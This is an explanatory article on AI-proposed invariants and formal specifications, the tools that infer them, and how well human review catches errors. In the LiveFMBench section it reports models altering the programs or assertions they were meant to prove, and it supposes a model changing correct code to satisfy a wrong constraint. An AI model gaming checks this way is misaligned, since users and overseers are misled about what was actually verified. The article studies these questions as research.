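# AI-proposed invariants and specifications, and their review by humans

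## What does the AI propose, and what does the human check?

A *constraint* is a checkable statement that every acceptable answer to a problem must satisfy. Engineers use constraints to catch errors in programs when they don't know the correct output. For example, if every road runs in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a route planner gives two different lengths, at least one of them is wrong. Writing good constraints takes time and skill, so researchers have begun to use language models to draft them. The tool or model that proposes these *candidate constraints* is the *proposer*. The *reviewer* is the person who accepts, rejects or corrects each candidate, a process called *vetting*.

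### The oracle problem

Testers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*. Most testing in industry has no automatic oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on the subject in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They report that decades of research have gone into tools that generate test inputs, but a person still has to check whether each output is right. Sometimes nobody can, because the right output isn't known in advance. The survey quotes the computer scientist Weyuker on programs written "in order to determine the answer in the first place".

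A person who doesn't know the right answer can still recognise some wrong ones. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large road network. Confirming that each step follows an existing road is easy, but confirming that no shorter path exists is hard. The paper proposes running the program again on related questions. The shortest distance from the destination back to the start should be the same, and if the path passes through some point in the middle, the shortest distances of the two halves should add up to the total. In the paper's example, a faulty line of code makes the program report a distance of 34 between two points. The number looks plausible, but the reversed question and the two half-questions together expose the fault.

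If an output fails a check of this kind, it is certainly wrong, or, if the check compares two outputs, at least one of them is. But an output may pass and still be wrong, as Chen and colleagues point out about automatic output checkers in general.

### Kinds of constraint

A *precondition* restricts the inputs that a program has to handle, and a *postcondition* states what must be true of its result. For a square-root function, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the result squared equals the input to within a small rounding error. Postconditions can also compare the state of a program before and after it runs. For example, a procedure that increments a counter should leave the counter one higher than before. A precondition and a postcondition together usually make up a *specification*, a formal description of what the program must do, but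 not necessarily how it does it.

An *invariant* is a property that holds at a given point of a program, or of an object, in every run. A bank-account object might have the invariant that its balance equals the sum of its recorded transactions after every operation. Loop invariants are less obvious. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) gives the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers. The method repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 12 and 18, the pair becomes 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The invariant is that the current pair always has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair.

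To show that this invariant is correct, one has to prove that it holds before the first subtraction and that any subtraction that starts with it true leaves it true. It must then hold when the loop stops. The two numbers are then equal, and the greatest common divisor of two equal numbers is the number itself, so the program's answer is right for every input on which it finishes. This proof doesn't require calculating any greatest common divisor by other means. A separate argument shows that the program does finish, because the larger number keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever.

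*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a *metamorphic relation* as a relation over at least two inputs and their outputs that must hold if the system is correct. The textbook example is sin(x) = sin(π − x), which can be used to test a sine function without a table of sines. The tester starts from a source input, derives a follow-up input from it, runs the system on both and compares the outputs. The relation need not be numerical. For example, a search for "A or B" should never return fewer pages than a search for "A" alone. For a system that labels the mood of a sentence, Zheng and colleagues suggest that "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should receive the same label. If the labels differ, something is wrong, even though no one has checked either label. This relation is less certain than the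 sine identity because it rests on a judgement about English, and a different pair of near-synonyms could break it without any fault in the system.

### Soundness and completeness in a sorting function

If a function should sort a list of numbers in ascending order, an obvious postcondition is that no element of the output is smaller than the one before it. This postcondition is *sound*, meaning that it never rejects correct behaviour. But it is nearly useless by itself, because a program that always returns an empty list also satisfies it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. A specification so weak that a useless program satisfies it is *vacuous*.

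Adding a second constraint, "the output is a rearrangement of the input", fixes this by requiring every value to occur exactly as often as before. For any list of numbers, only one list satisfies both constraints, so together they reject every incorrect answer. A set of constraints that rejects every incorrect answer is *complete*. Formal treatments of sorting use these same two constraints. Examples include *Theory Sort*, an entry in an archive of machine-checked proofs, and *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026).

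In symbols, write correct(x, y) when y is an acceptable output for input x, and C(x, y) when the pair satisfies the constraint C.

- C is sound if correct(x, y) ⇒ C(x, y) for all x and y.
- The set C₁, …, Cₙ is complete if C₁(x, y) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(x, y) ⇒ correct(x, y) for all x and y.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the two words this way. Barr and colleagues reverse them because they ask whether an oracle's acceptance can be trusted, so anyone moving between the two literatures has to swap the terms.

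A set of constraints can easily look complete when it isn't. For example, the input [2, 1, 2] has only one correct output, [1, 2, 2].

| Constraints on the output | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order; same length as the input | [7, 7, 7] |
| In order; same length; same distinct values | [1, 1, 2] |
| In order; a rearrangement of the input | none |

Venter published the third row as a real specification in *sort*, a page of documentation for the programming language Slim. The postcondition requires the same length, the same set of values and ascending order. Turning a list into a set discards repetitions, so the postcondition would accept 1, 2, 2 as the result of sorting 2, 1, 1. Venter remarks that it is probably stronger than what the actual implementation provides, but for lists with repeated values it is too weak. The course notes *Week 9* make a related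 mistake. They correctly state that a program returning the empty list would satisfy "in order" alone, but wrongly claim that it would also satisfy "rearrangement" alone. It would do so only if the input were empty, whereas a program that returns its input unchanged always would. Both mistakes come from people who were thinking about how to specify sorting, which is about as well understood as any problem in computing.

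It is just as easy to write a specification that is too strict. "Each element is larger than the one before" reads almost like "in order", but it rejects the sorted list [1, 2, 2], so it is unsound.

Completeness also depends on what people want from the program. Suppose the list holds employee records and the program sorts them by surname. The two conditions let the program place two people called Smith in either order. If the personnel office needs them to stay in the order they joined, the conditions are incomplete, even though they were complete for plain numbers.

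Vetting can go wrong in two ways that correspond to these definitions. The reviewer may accept a wrong constraint, say the "larger than" version. A correct sorting program then fails the check as soon as a list contains a repeated value, and with luck someone investigates and finds that the constraint was at fault. With less luck a programmer, or a model writing code to fit the constraint, "fixes" the program by dropping repeated values. The other failure is that nobody proposes a constraint that the set needs. Wrong answers then pass, and no alarm prompts anyone to look. (A reviewer who rejects a good candidate by mistake leaves the same hole, but at least a person had the candidate in view.)

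Reviewing candidate constraints one at a time is a good way to find wrong ones but a poor way to notice missing ones. A reviewer can determine whether a constraint is sound by reading it and thinking about the problem, but completeness depends on the whole set. Someone who correctly approves "the output is in order" hasn't learned whether the list also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

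### From proposal to use

The procedure has four steps. First, the AI reads the available material, which may be a request in English, documentation, source code or records of earlier runs, and proposes candidate constraints. A machine then filters the candidates, and a human reviews those that remain. Finally, the machine checks any number of answers against the approved constraints.

For the sorting function a model might propose four candidates: the output is in order; each element is larger than the one before; the output has the same length as the input; and sorting the reversed input gives the same result, which is a metamorphic relation. The filter tries them on answers that somebody already trusts. If [2, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 2] is among these, the second candidate fails and disappears before it costs the reviewer any time. If the only trusted example is [3, 1, 2] → [1, 2, 3], it survives,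 and the reviewer has to spot the problem unaided. The filter is only as good as its examples. (A machine can also estimate how much a set lets through, by deliberately spoiling correct outputs and counting how many of the spoiled ones the constraints notice.)

Suppose the filter works and the reviewer correctly approves the remaining three as sound. A program that always returns a list of zeros as long as its input would still satisfy all three, because the zeros are in order, there are as many of them as there should be, and reversing the input doesn't change the output.

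The human can also do something easier than reading formulas. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, turns a request into several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user about one such case. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. A "no" means that the result should contain each shared value once, so the system discards the programs that keep the duplicates. Each test is easy to judge because it covers only one input, but it leaves the correct output for every other input unspecified.

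The idea of asking a person to confirm what a tool has inferred is older than language models. Barr and colleagues mention JWalk, a tool that learned properties of a piece of code step by step and had the tester confirm them. They also imagined a programming environment that would watch test runs for relations that kept holding and suggest them as possible metamorphic relations.

### Who writes constraints, and who can say that they are right

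Barr and colleagues observe in their survey that practitioners do not often write specifications, and that the ones they do write soon fall out of date. Yet 317 of the 694 publications they collected deal with oracles that start from a formal specification, by far the largest group. Programmers have also had to write loop invariants themselves. Furia and colleagues note that many still find this hard, although a full proof of correctness generally needs an invariant for every loop. For metamorphic testing, Zheng and colleagues name the manual effort and expertise needed to find good relations as a long-standing obstacle to wider use. The tools that check programs against specifications have matured, but many projects have no specifications for them to use.

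Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues for *intent formalization*, the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into checkable specifications. These can range from a few tests to complete descriptions from which a tool generates the code. He argues that AI systems now write code faster than people can review it, and that the code tends to look right whether or not it is. Since the person now supervises the work instead of writing the code, and often reads little of it, a specification may be the only place left to compare what the user wants with what the program does.

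The hard part is then translating the user's wishes into a specification. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps a single copy of each value. Another wants [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated value entirely. Each reading has a precise postcondition, and analyzing the words "remove duplicates" cannot reveal which one the user meant. Code can be checked against a specification, but a specification can only be checked against the user's intention, so Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness. Automatic measures can sometimes stand in for the user, and good design can make each question to the user more informative, but neither removes the need to ask.

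The argument is strongest for requests that are open to more than one reading. It is weaker for the sine function, because once somebody has asked for a sine function, mathematics settles which relations hold. The argument also doesn't show that users are good at recognising what they meant in formal notation, even though they have the final say on what that was. Lahiri himself reports a specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repetitions, but it never required the result to contain *all* the common elements, so the empty list satisfies it, as with sorting.

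This approach appeals to people who supervise AI systems because they can approve a constraint once and then have it checked as often as necessary. They ask a model for answers they could not have produced themselves, much as Weyuker's programmers did with their programs, and Zheng and colleagues observe that labelling answers by hand does not scale to the volume and variety of what language models are asked to do. A supervisor who cannot find the shortest route through a large network can still understand why the shortest route back should be equally long, and can apply that constraint to a million routes. It is not yet known whether this works when the proposer is more capable than the reviewer. The approach also requires a task where at least part of what makes an answer correct can be checked, as it can in route-finding and sorting. Zheng and colleagues list "helpful", "harmless" and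 "unbiased" among the requirements that are hard to turn into exact assertions. For those, a supervisor may have only partial constraints to vet, such as a rule that changing the name on a job application should not change the assessment.

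## How are invariants inferred from programs and their runs?

Most programs come without written invariants, but anyone who has the code can run it and see which properties keep holding. Software engineers automated this in the late 1990s, and researchers still compare newer ways of proposing invariants with the tools from that time.

### Daikon: properties that no run has broken

The best-known of these tools is Daikon. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) describes how it works. The tool first *instruments* the program by inserting code that records the values of variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure. Someone then runs the program on a set of tests. Daikon has a fixed list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x lies between a and b", "x ≤ y", "z = ax + by + c" and "the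 list is sorted", and it tries each one on every suitable combination of variables. It also tries them on a few quantities that the program doesn't name, such as the length or sum of a list. It drops each candidate at the first recorded value that contradicts it. Finally, it estimates how likely each remaining candidate was to hold by coincidence, and reports only those for which this is improbable.

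Suppose a bank has a procedure that takes a balance and a withdrawal and returns the new balance. If the withdrawal is larger than the balance, the procedure refuses it and returns the old balance.

| Run | Balance | Amount | New balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Here is what happens to five of the candidates:

| Candidate | After three runs | After four runs |
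|---|---|---|
| new balance = balance − amount | survives | discarded |
| amount < new balance | survives | discarded |
| new balance ≤ balance | survives | survives |
| new balance ≥ 0 | survives | survives |
| balance is a multiple of 10 | survives | survives |

After three runs, "new balance = balance − amount" seems to describe exactly what the procedure does. The fourth run, the first in which somebody tried to overdraw the account, shows that it is false. "Balance is a multiple of 10" is also false in general, but it will stay on the list until somebody tests a balance such as 45. A check for coincidence may not remove it, because four random whole-number balances would all be multiples of 10 only once in 10,000 times. The test balances were not random, though, since people who write tests tend to choose round numbers.

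Ernst and colleagues show a similar problem in a textbook program that adds up a list. They ran it on 100 random lists of 7 to 13 numbers between −100 and 100. Daikon found the textbook's loop invariant, that the running total equals the sum of the elements read so far. It also reported that the list has between 7 and 13 elements, which is a fact about the test data, and that the first element is never zero. Daikon reports that a variable is never zero only if the calculated chance of missing zero by accident is below a threshold, here 1%. The calculation treats r different values, including zero, as equally likely, so the chance that v recorded values all miss zero is (1 − 1/r)^v. With r at about 200 and 100 lists, this is about 60%, so Daikon did not report the property at the start of the program. Inside the loop, it recorded the same first elements repeatedly, 1,107 times in all, which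 lowered the calculated chance to about 0.4%. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much lower threshold for real use, and they planned to stop counting unchanged values again inside the loop. On another 100 lists, with more varied lengths and values, the output was almost exactly the textbook's invariants.

Even tests that reach every part of the code can still lead to wrong invariants. *Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from the controller of an aircraft's wheel brakes. Six tests with pedal positions from 0 to 5 covered every branch of the code, and Daikon inferred six candidate invariants, including that the position is never negative and that it is always below 100. The paper's tool turns such candidates into checks inside the program. It then uses *symbolic execution*, which treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values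 that would make a check fail. The tool found the positions −1000 and 100, which refuted these two candidates, and later 101, which refuted the weaker candidate "at most 100". Three of the six original candidates were wrong.

In *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* (2002), Nimmer and Ernst measured how often Daikon goes wrong when given decent tests. They passed its output for 11 Java programs to ESC/Java, a tool that tries to prove annotations without running the code. They then edited the annotations until ESC/Java could also rule out run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. ESC/Java verified 530 of the 554 invariants Daikon had reported, a precision of 0.96. Nimmer and Ernst had to add another 55, so Daikon had found 530 of the 585 invariants in the final sets, a recall of 0.91.

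That is much better than the bank example suggests, but the conditions were favourable. The largest program had 1,031 lines, not counting comments and blanks. Some of the original test suites called each procedure only three or four times, and Nimmer and Ernst extended them, usually in less than half an hour. They often worked out what to add by looking at the invariants that ESC/Java could not verify. For example, the tests for dividing polynomials had used negative coefficients only with a numerator of −1, and Daikon had inferred this as a property of the program. ESC/Java also takes shortcuts, such as assuming that a loop runs at most once, so its verification is slightly weaker than a full proof. On the other hand, most of the 24 unverified invariants were true, but ESC/Java could not prove them.

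The recall figure measures whether Daikon found enough invariants to rule out run-time errors. A program without run-time errors can still compute the wrong result, so the figure is weak evidence of completeness.

### Houdini: guess everything, delete what fails

*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (Flanagan and Leino, 2000) describes a tool that starts from the code instead of from test runs. Houdini generates many candidate annotations from templates and checks them with ESC/Java. For an integer variable f, the candidates include f < 0, f ≥ 0, f ≠ 0 and comparisons with other variables. Contradictory candidates do no harm, because at least one of them will fail the check.

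Houdini deletes every annotation that ESC/Java refutes and then runs the check again, because one deletion can undermine other annotations. Suppose a procedure returns a non-null result only if its argument is not null. If some caller might pass null, Houdini deletes the precondition "the argument is not null", and in the next round ESC/Java also refutes the postcondition "the result is not null". Houdini stops when it has nothing left to delete. Flanagan and Leino note that the remaining annotations are the unique largest subset of the guesses that ESC/Java accepts.

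Houdini made 25,703 guesses about a program of 36,000 lines and kept 31% of them. Many of those it kept were trivial, for example that the length of an array is at least −1. Houdini has the advantage over Daikon that its results don't depend on anyone's choice of tests, but it deletes true annotations that ESC/Java is too weak to prove. It also doesn't guess "either … or" statements, so it would miss the bank's actual rule, that the new balance is either the old balance minus the amount or the old balance unchanged.

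Flanagan and Leino used the surviving annotations to reduce false alarms from ESC/Java. People still had to inspect the remaining warnings. On the same large program, inspecting the first hundred took nine hours and revealed three real errors. Flanagan and Leino were surprised that the most important part of the user interface was the display of deleted annotations, which linked each one to the line of code that had refuted it. A user who expects a procedure to receive only non-null arguments can look up why Houdini deleted that precondition, and may find a bug in the linked line.

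### Inferred constraints and those that programmers write

In some programming languages, notably Eiffel, programmers routinely write *contracts* (preconditions, postconditions and invariants embedded in the code), so a tool's output can be compared with what people wrote for the same program. Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 classes from standard libraries and student projects. (A *class* is a unit of code that defines one kind of object, such as a list or a bank account.) Daikon generated about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but it found only about 60% of theirs. About a third of its clauses were incorrect or irrelevant.

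Daikon produced more than 19,500 clauses, or roughly 780 per class, so a reviewer would have to reject a third of them, about 260 per class. About 40% of what the programmers had thought worth stating would still be missing. The programmers' contracts are also an imperfect standard for comparison, since Polikarpova and colleagues describe such contracts as generally partial and occasionally wrong. Meyer (2009), in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines*, comments that people and machines are "good at different things". Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring Better Contracts*, were more critical of the tools of the time, writing that the inferred contracts tended to be simple assertions of the kind that programmers find easy to write anyway.

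### Loop invariants from language models

Templates limit both Daikon and Houdini. A language model has no fixed list of templates and can also use comments and variable names. Its guesses may be nonsense, so most systems still use a conventional checker to test them. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on one such checker, describes the usual arrangement. The model receives the loop, the surrounding code and the property to prove, and it proposes several invariants. The checker keeps those it can prove and returns the others to the model for another attempt. Loopy does this with an adapted version of Houdini's deletion procedure. As feedback, LaM4Inv gives the model a counterexample, while *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) proposes pointing out faulty steps in the model's reasoning.

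The checker has to prove that the invariant is true and that the desired result, Q, follows from it once the loop stops. A true invariant may be too weak to prove Q. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must end with x ≠ 700. The invariant x > 0 is true but doesn't rule out 700, which is positive. The invariant that x always leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 does rule it out, because 700 leaves remainder 0.

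*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) summarises an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 had up to five attempts at each of 106 C programs. The model produced valid invariants for 75 of them, but these were enough to verify only 22 programs with one checker and 36 with another.

Models have since become much better, at least on short programs. A common benchmark, Code2Inv, has 133 C programs with one loop each. According to *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025), the conventional checker ESBMC solved 68 of them, and a system that combined GPT-4 with a checker solved 107. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* cites a later system that combined reasoning models with solvers and reportedly solved all 133.

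Wei and colleagues tested their system, Quokka, on a harder set of 866 programs from a verification competition. These average 52 lines, and many have several loops, functions or pointers. The best of the nine models, GPT-5.2, proposed an invariant that Quokka's checker, UAutomizer, could verify for 710 programs, compared with 342 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Quokka beat earlier systems built on language models. However, UAutomizer can also find invariants without a language model. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, GPT-5.2's suggestions let it solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone. With a limit of 500 seconds, they added only one, so on this benchmark the models mainly save time.

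People don't need to review a loop invariant of this kind if the checker proves that it is true and that Q follows from it. Human judgement goes into choosing Q, which these benchmarks supply with the program.

### Class invariants and ClassInvGen

A *class invariant* is a property that every object of a class has before and after each public operation. For example, in an AVL tree, which keeps data in order, the two branches below any point may differ in height by at most one. Such invariants are hard to write because they depend on every operation of the class. Lahiri, one of the developers of the tool ClassInvGen, argues that one well-chosen class invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, which could save reviewers a lot of reading.

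*ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to read C++ classes and write invariants and tests for them. The tests only call the class's operations in various orders, without stating what the results should be. The tool runs these tests while checking the candidate invariants. If a candidate fails, the tool returns it to the model with the error message, up to three times, and discards it if it still fails.

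GPT-4o proposed about 25 different invariants for each of nine textbook data structures. Without the filter, an average of 77% passed a separate set of unit tests, ranging from 55% for a heap to 100% for a queue. With the filter and one round of repair, all of them passed, and Sun and colleagues found no false ones when they read through the filtered invariants. When they used Daikon instead of the model, it found about five invariants per structure, 47 in total, and seven were false even though they had passed the same unit tests. One of the false invariants was that the elements of a vector are always in ascending order, because both sets of tests happened to add elements in that order. Of the 40 correct ones, 27 expressed only that the object exists and stays where it is in memory. The comparison probably favors the model somewhat, since Sun and colleagues suspect that Daikon is less mature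 for C++ than for Java.

The ClassInvGen paper estimates completeness by making small changes to the programs and counting how many of these *mutants* the invariants expose. ClassInvGen's invariants caught 118 of the 1,057 mutants that the existing unit tests had missed, about 11%. They caught a third of those for the vector and none for the AVL tree, although the model had found all three of the AVL tree's essential invariants. No set of class invariants could catch every mutant, because some mutants behave exactly like the original program and others affect only functions that read the data. Still, even if a reviewer correctly approved every one of these invariants, the set would miss most of the errors that the tests had missed.

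ClassInvGen produced more useless invariants on real code. Sun and colleagues ran it on a 1,635-line class from Z3, a widely used solver, and one of Z3's authors judged the 56 results.

| Verdict | Distinct invariants |
|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 11 |
| Correct, of limited use | 5 |
| Correct but useless | 16 |
| Incorrect | 2 |

The other 22 were repetitions. The 11 useful ones included the two that Z3's developers had written, which Sun and colleagues had removed from the code before giving it to the model. An expert may well think it worthwhile to read 56 candidates to gain nine new invariants. But this is one expert's opinion of one class, and he knew the code unusually well.

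### What the code cannot reveal

All of these methods take the program as given. Suppose the bank's programmer forgot to refuse large withdrawals. The fourth run, with a balance of 40 and a withdrawal of 60, now returns −20. Daikon keeps "new balance = balance − amount", which is true in every run, but discards "new balance ≥ 0", the constraint that would have exposed the bug. Better testing makes this worse, because the correct constraint would have survived without the fourth run. Houdini would also delete that constraint, since no checker can prove it of the faulty program. Nimmer and Ernst state that the inferred specification describes the program's actual behaviour, which may differ from what the programmer intended, and that no checker can measure the difference.

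A language model is less tied to the code. Its training text covers bank accounts and AVL trees, so it may propose that a balance is never negative even if the program allows negative balances. In ClassInvGen, however, this candidate would fail on the faulty program and the filter would remove it. A candidate can fail because it is wrong or because the program is, and the filter removes it in either case. This caused little trouble in the textbook experiment because Sun and colleagues had first corrected the bugs they found in the nine programs. Few people who want invariants for their code can start with programs that have already been checked and corrected.

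A function's callers sometimes provide further evidence of what it is meant to do. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model examine the callers as well as the function, because a model that sees only the function may mistake an error for intended behaviour. The model considers what the callers pass in, what they check beforehand and how they use the result. In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory without checking that they are there, and the model first proposes only that the address must not be null. The checker finds a case with fewer than four bytes. No caller in the program can produce this case, so the model tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes. If a function and its callers suggest conflicting conditions, the system records the conflict, which is a natural place for a reviewer to look. But whoever wrote the callers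 may have had the same misunderstanding as whoever wrote the function, so a written requirement would be more independent evidence of what the program is for.

The same limit applies outside software. One could infer what a thousand routes from an AI route planner have in common, but the result would describe what the planner usually does, including its regular mistakes. Proof-based filters are even harder to apply outside software, because they need a formal description of how the system produces its answers.

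A person can find a bug by noticing that an expected invariant is missing from the inferred ones. Nimmer and Ernst expected Daikon to report that a textbook stack keeps its unused slots empty, but the invariant didn't appear. They found that the operation for clearing the stack left the old elements in place, and they corrected the program.

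## How well do language models turn written requirements into formal specifications?

A constraint derived from code can reproduce the code's mistakes. An alternative is to derive it from text that explains the program's purpose, such as a comment, a manual page or a problem statement. Translating such text into formal notation used to take a specialist. A language model can now produce a draft in seconds, but the draft may not mean the same as the text.

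Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They gave models the written description of a function and asked for a postcondition written as an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. A good assertion had to hold for the results of a correct program and fail for those of faulty ones. The postconditions were generally correct, and they caught 64 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of past bugs from real Java projects. But an assertion checks only the run in progress. In most of the studies from 2026, researchers ask for specifications that a *verifier* can use to prove a program correct for every permitted input.

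### Generating and repairing a specification

Most systems follow the same procedure. The prompt contains the requirement and usually the function's *signature*, meaning the names and types of its inputs and output. It may also contain documentation, worked examples or the code itself. The model writes a specification in the language of a particular verifier. A parser checks the syntax, and then either the verifier tries to prove that a program satisfies the specification or a test program tries it on examples. If a check fails, the model uses the error message to revise the specification, as in the work on loop invariants.

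*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment of this kind for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The model receives a problem from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and a file with two blanks, one for the precondition and one for the postcondition. It can read the Verus documentation, edit files and run a command that checks its draft against three sample cases, with no limit on the number of attempts until it has used 75 minutes or $2.50.

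Models can do much better when they revise their work using a verifier's feedback than when they start over. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five fresh attempts with five rounds of such revision. On 360 recent C programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on 25.83% with fresh attempts and 57.50% with revision. On 270 older and easier programs, the figures were 67.04% and 79.26%. The models were given a program with an assertion already in it, rather than a written requirement, and had to add the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that the verifier needed to prove the assertion.

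When Xu and colleagues prompted the models directly, without the pipeline that handles revision, every model sometimes altered the program or the assertion it was supposed to prove, in some cases making the task easier. Depending on the model and the set of programs, 9% to 73% of outputs contained such changes. In one case, the assertion required every element of an array to be zero, and the model added an exception that allowed some elements to be one. The exception could never apply in that program, but the verifier was no longer proving what the user had asked. Excluding the altered outputs lowered the scores by about a fifth. Xu and colleagues could detect these changes automatically because they had the original assertion to compare with. This check is impossible when a model writes the specification itself from an English requirement, because there is no formal original.

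### Compiling, verifying and being right

Calling a model-written specification "valid" may mean that it compiles, that some program verifies against it, or that it has the same meaning as the written requirement. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another.

In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the requirement is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or to return −1 if the number doesn't occur. A model might write the postcondition "either the result is −1 and the number does not occur, or the result is a position that holds the number". This compiles, and a correct program verifies against it, but it omits the requirement that the position be the first. For the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number 20, the correct answer is 1, but a program that returned 3 would also satisfy the postcondition and pass verification.

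Language models can struggle even to write specifications that parse when the specification language is unfamiliar. TLA+ is a language for describing how a system with several interacting parts moves from one state to the next, and Amazon has used it to check the design of its databases. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to write 26 published TLA+ specifications from their English comments. With the most successful style of prompt, the TLA+ parser accepted only 26.6% of attempts by the 25 models with openly available weights. Typical mistakes were semicolons carried over from languages such as C and Java, and textbook symbols such as ∧ in place of TLA+'s plain-text operators.

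GPT-5 did much better on syntax, and the parser accepted all 26 of its specifications. Only 7 then passed the model checker, a tool that explores every reachable state of a small version of the system. The open-weight models passed the checker in 8.6% of attempts with one style of prompt and never with the other three. The zero results are hardly informative, because Bisharat and colleagues trace most of those failures to problems in their test set-up, such as modules the checker couldn't find.

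Bisharat and colleagues call passing the model checker "semantic correctness", but the checker isn't given the English description. It would pass a specification of a lock that no process ever requests, because two processes would then never hold the lock at once. The ranking of the models is another reason for caution. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 passed 14 of the 26 under the most favourable prompt, twice as many as GPT-5 passed under a different prompt, while the 70-billion-parameter version passed none. It is hard to believe that the small model understood twice as many descriptions as GPT-5.

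A specification can also be correct while its proof fails. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested three older models on 303 C functions, many of which rearrange data in memory. VeriFast, the verifier, requires many auxiliary annotations for such code. In one of their examples, a function that appends an item to a list, 16 lines of code require 34 lines of annotation.

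At least two researchers compared each generated precondition and postcondition with the intended ones. When the models worked from an English description, 71% of these contracts were equivalent to the intended ones, 11% were stricter, 13% were weaker, and the rest differed in other ways. But VeriFast could verify only 24.6% of the functions. Fan and colleagues repaired a sample of the failures by hand and found that 94% of the errors were mistakes in using VeriFast, such as in its syntax or its rules for reasoning about memory, and few were errors of logic.

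Fan and colleagues' figure of 83% for preserved behaviour includes contracts that are stricter than intended. This is generous, because a postcondition that demands more than the user wanted may reject correct programs. The researchers who compared the generated contracts with the intended ones disagreed in more than 275 cases that started from English, which Fan and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in the descriptions. Since these experts could see the intended contract, a reviewer who has only the English text can expect some difficulty too.

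### Testing specifications on right and wrong answers

To find out whether a specification matches its requirement, one can try it on inputs and outputs whose status is already known. This is difficult in Verus because its specifications are logical statements, which a computer can't normally run. Agarwal and colleagues extended the tool so that it could translate most of them into ordinary code that takes an input, or an input with its output, and answers yes or no. They then tested specifications for 581 Codeforces problems on four kinds of case. The search for the first position of a number illustrates them:

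| Kind of case | Average per problem | Example | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input, to accept | 80 | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | The precondition requires each element to be larger than the last |
| Invalid input, to reject | 21 | [3, 2, 3], which is unsorted | The precondition checks only the length of the list |
| Correct output, to accept | 78 | −1 when searching for 24 | The postcondition doesn't allow −1 |
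| Wrong output, to reject | 55 | Position 3 when searching for 20 | The postcondition allows any position that holds 20 |

Many of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from Codeforces "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input that they expect to make a rival's program fail. If the website rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the rival's program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. Unlike the outputs of mutants, these wrong answers come from mistakes that real programmers made, often in programs that had already passed the official tests.

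| Model | Accepts all correct cases | Also rejects all wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

(Like Barr and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round.)

About a quarter of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications that accepted every correct case also accepted at least one wrong case. A reviewer who tested only correct cases would have missed these errors. The three sample cases given to the models also all showed correct behaviour, so the models could use them to find out that a draft was too strict, but not that it was too lenient. Gemini 3.1 Pro nevertheless lost few points on the wrong cases, so it must usually have worked out what to reject from the problem statement.

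The scores depend on how thorough the tests are. Agarwal and colleagues found that a smaller set of tests would have given the models higher scores, and that the hacks exposed errors the official tests missed. Adding cases helped less as the set grew, so the full set probably finds most of the errors that cases of these kinds can expose, but it can't establish that the remaining 77.8% are all correct.

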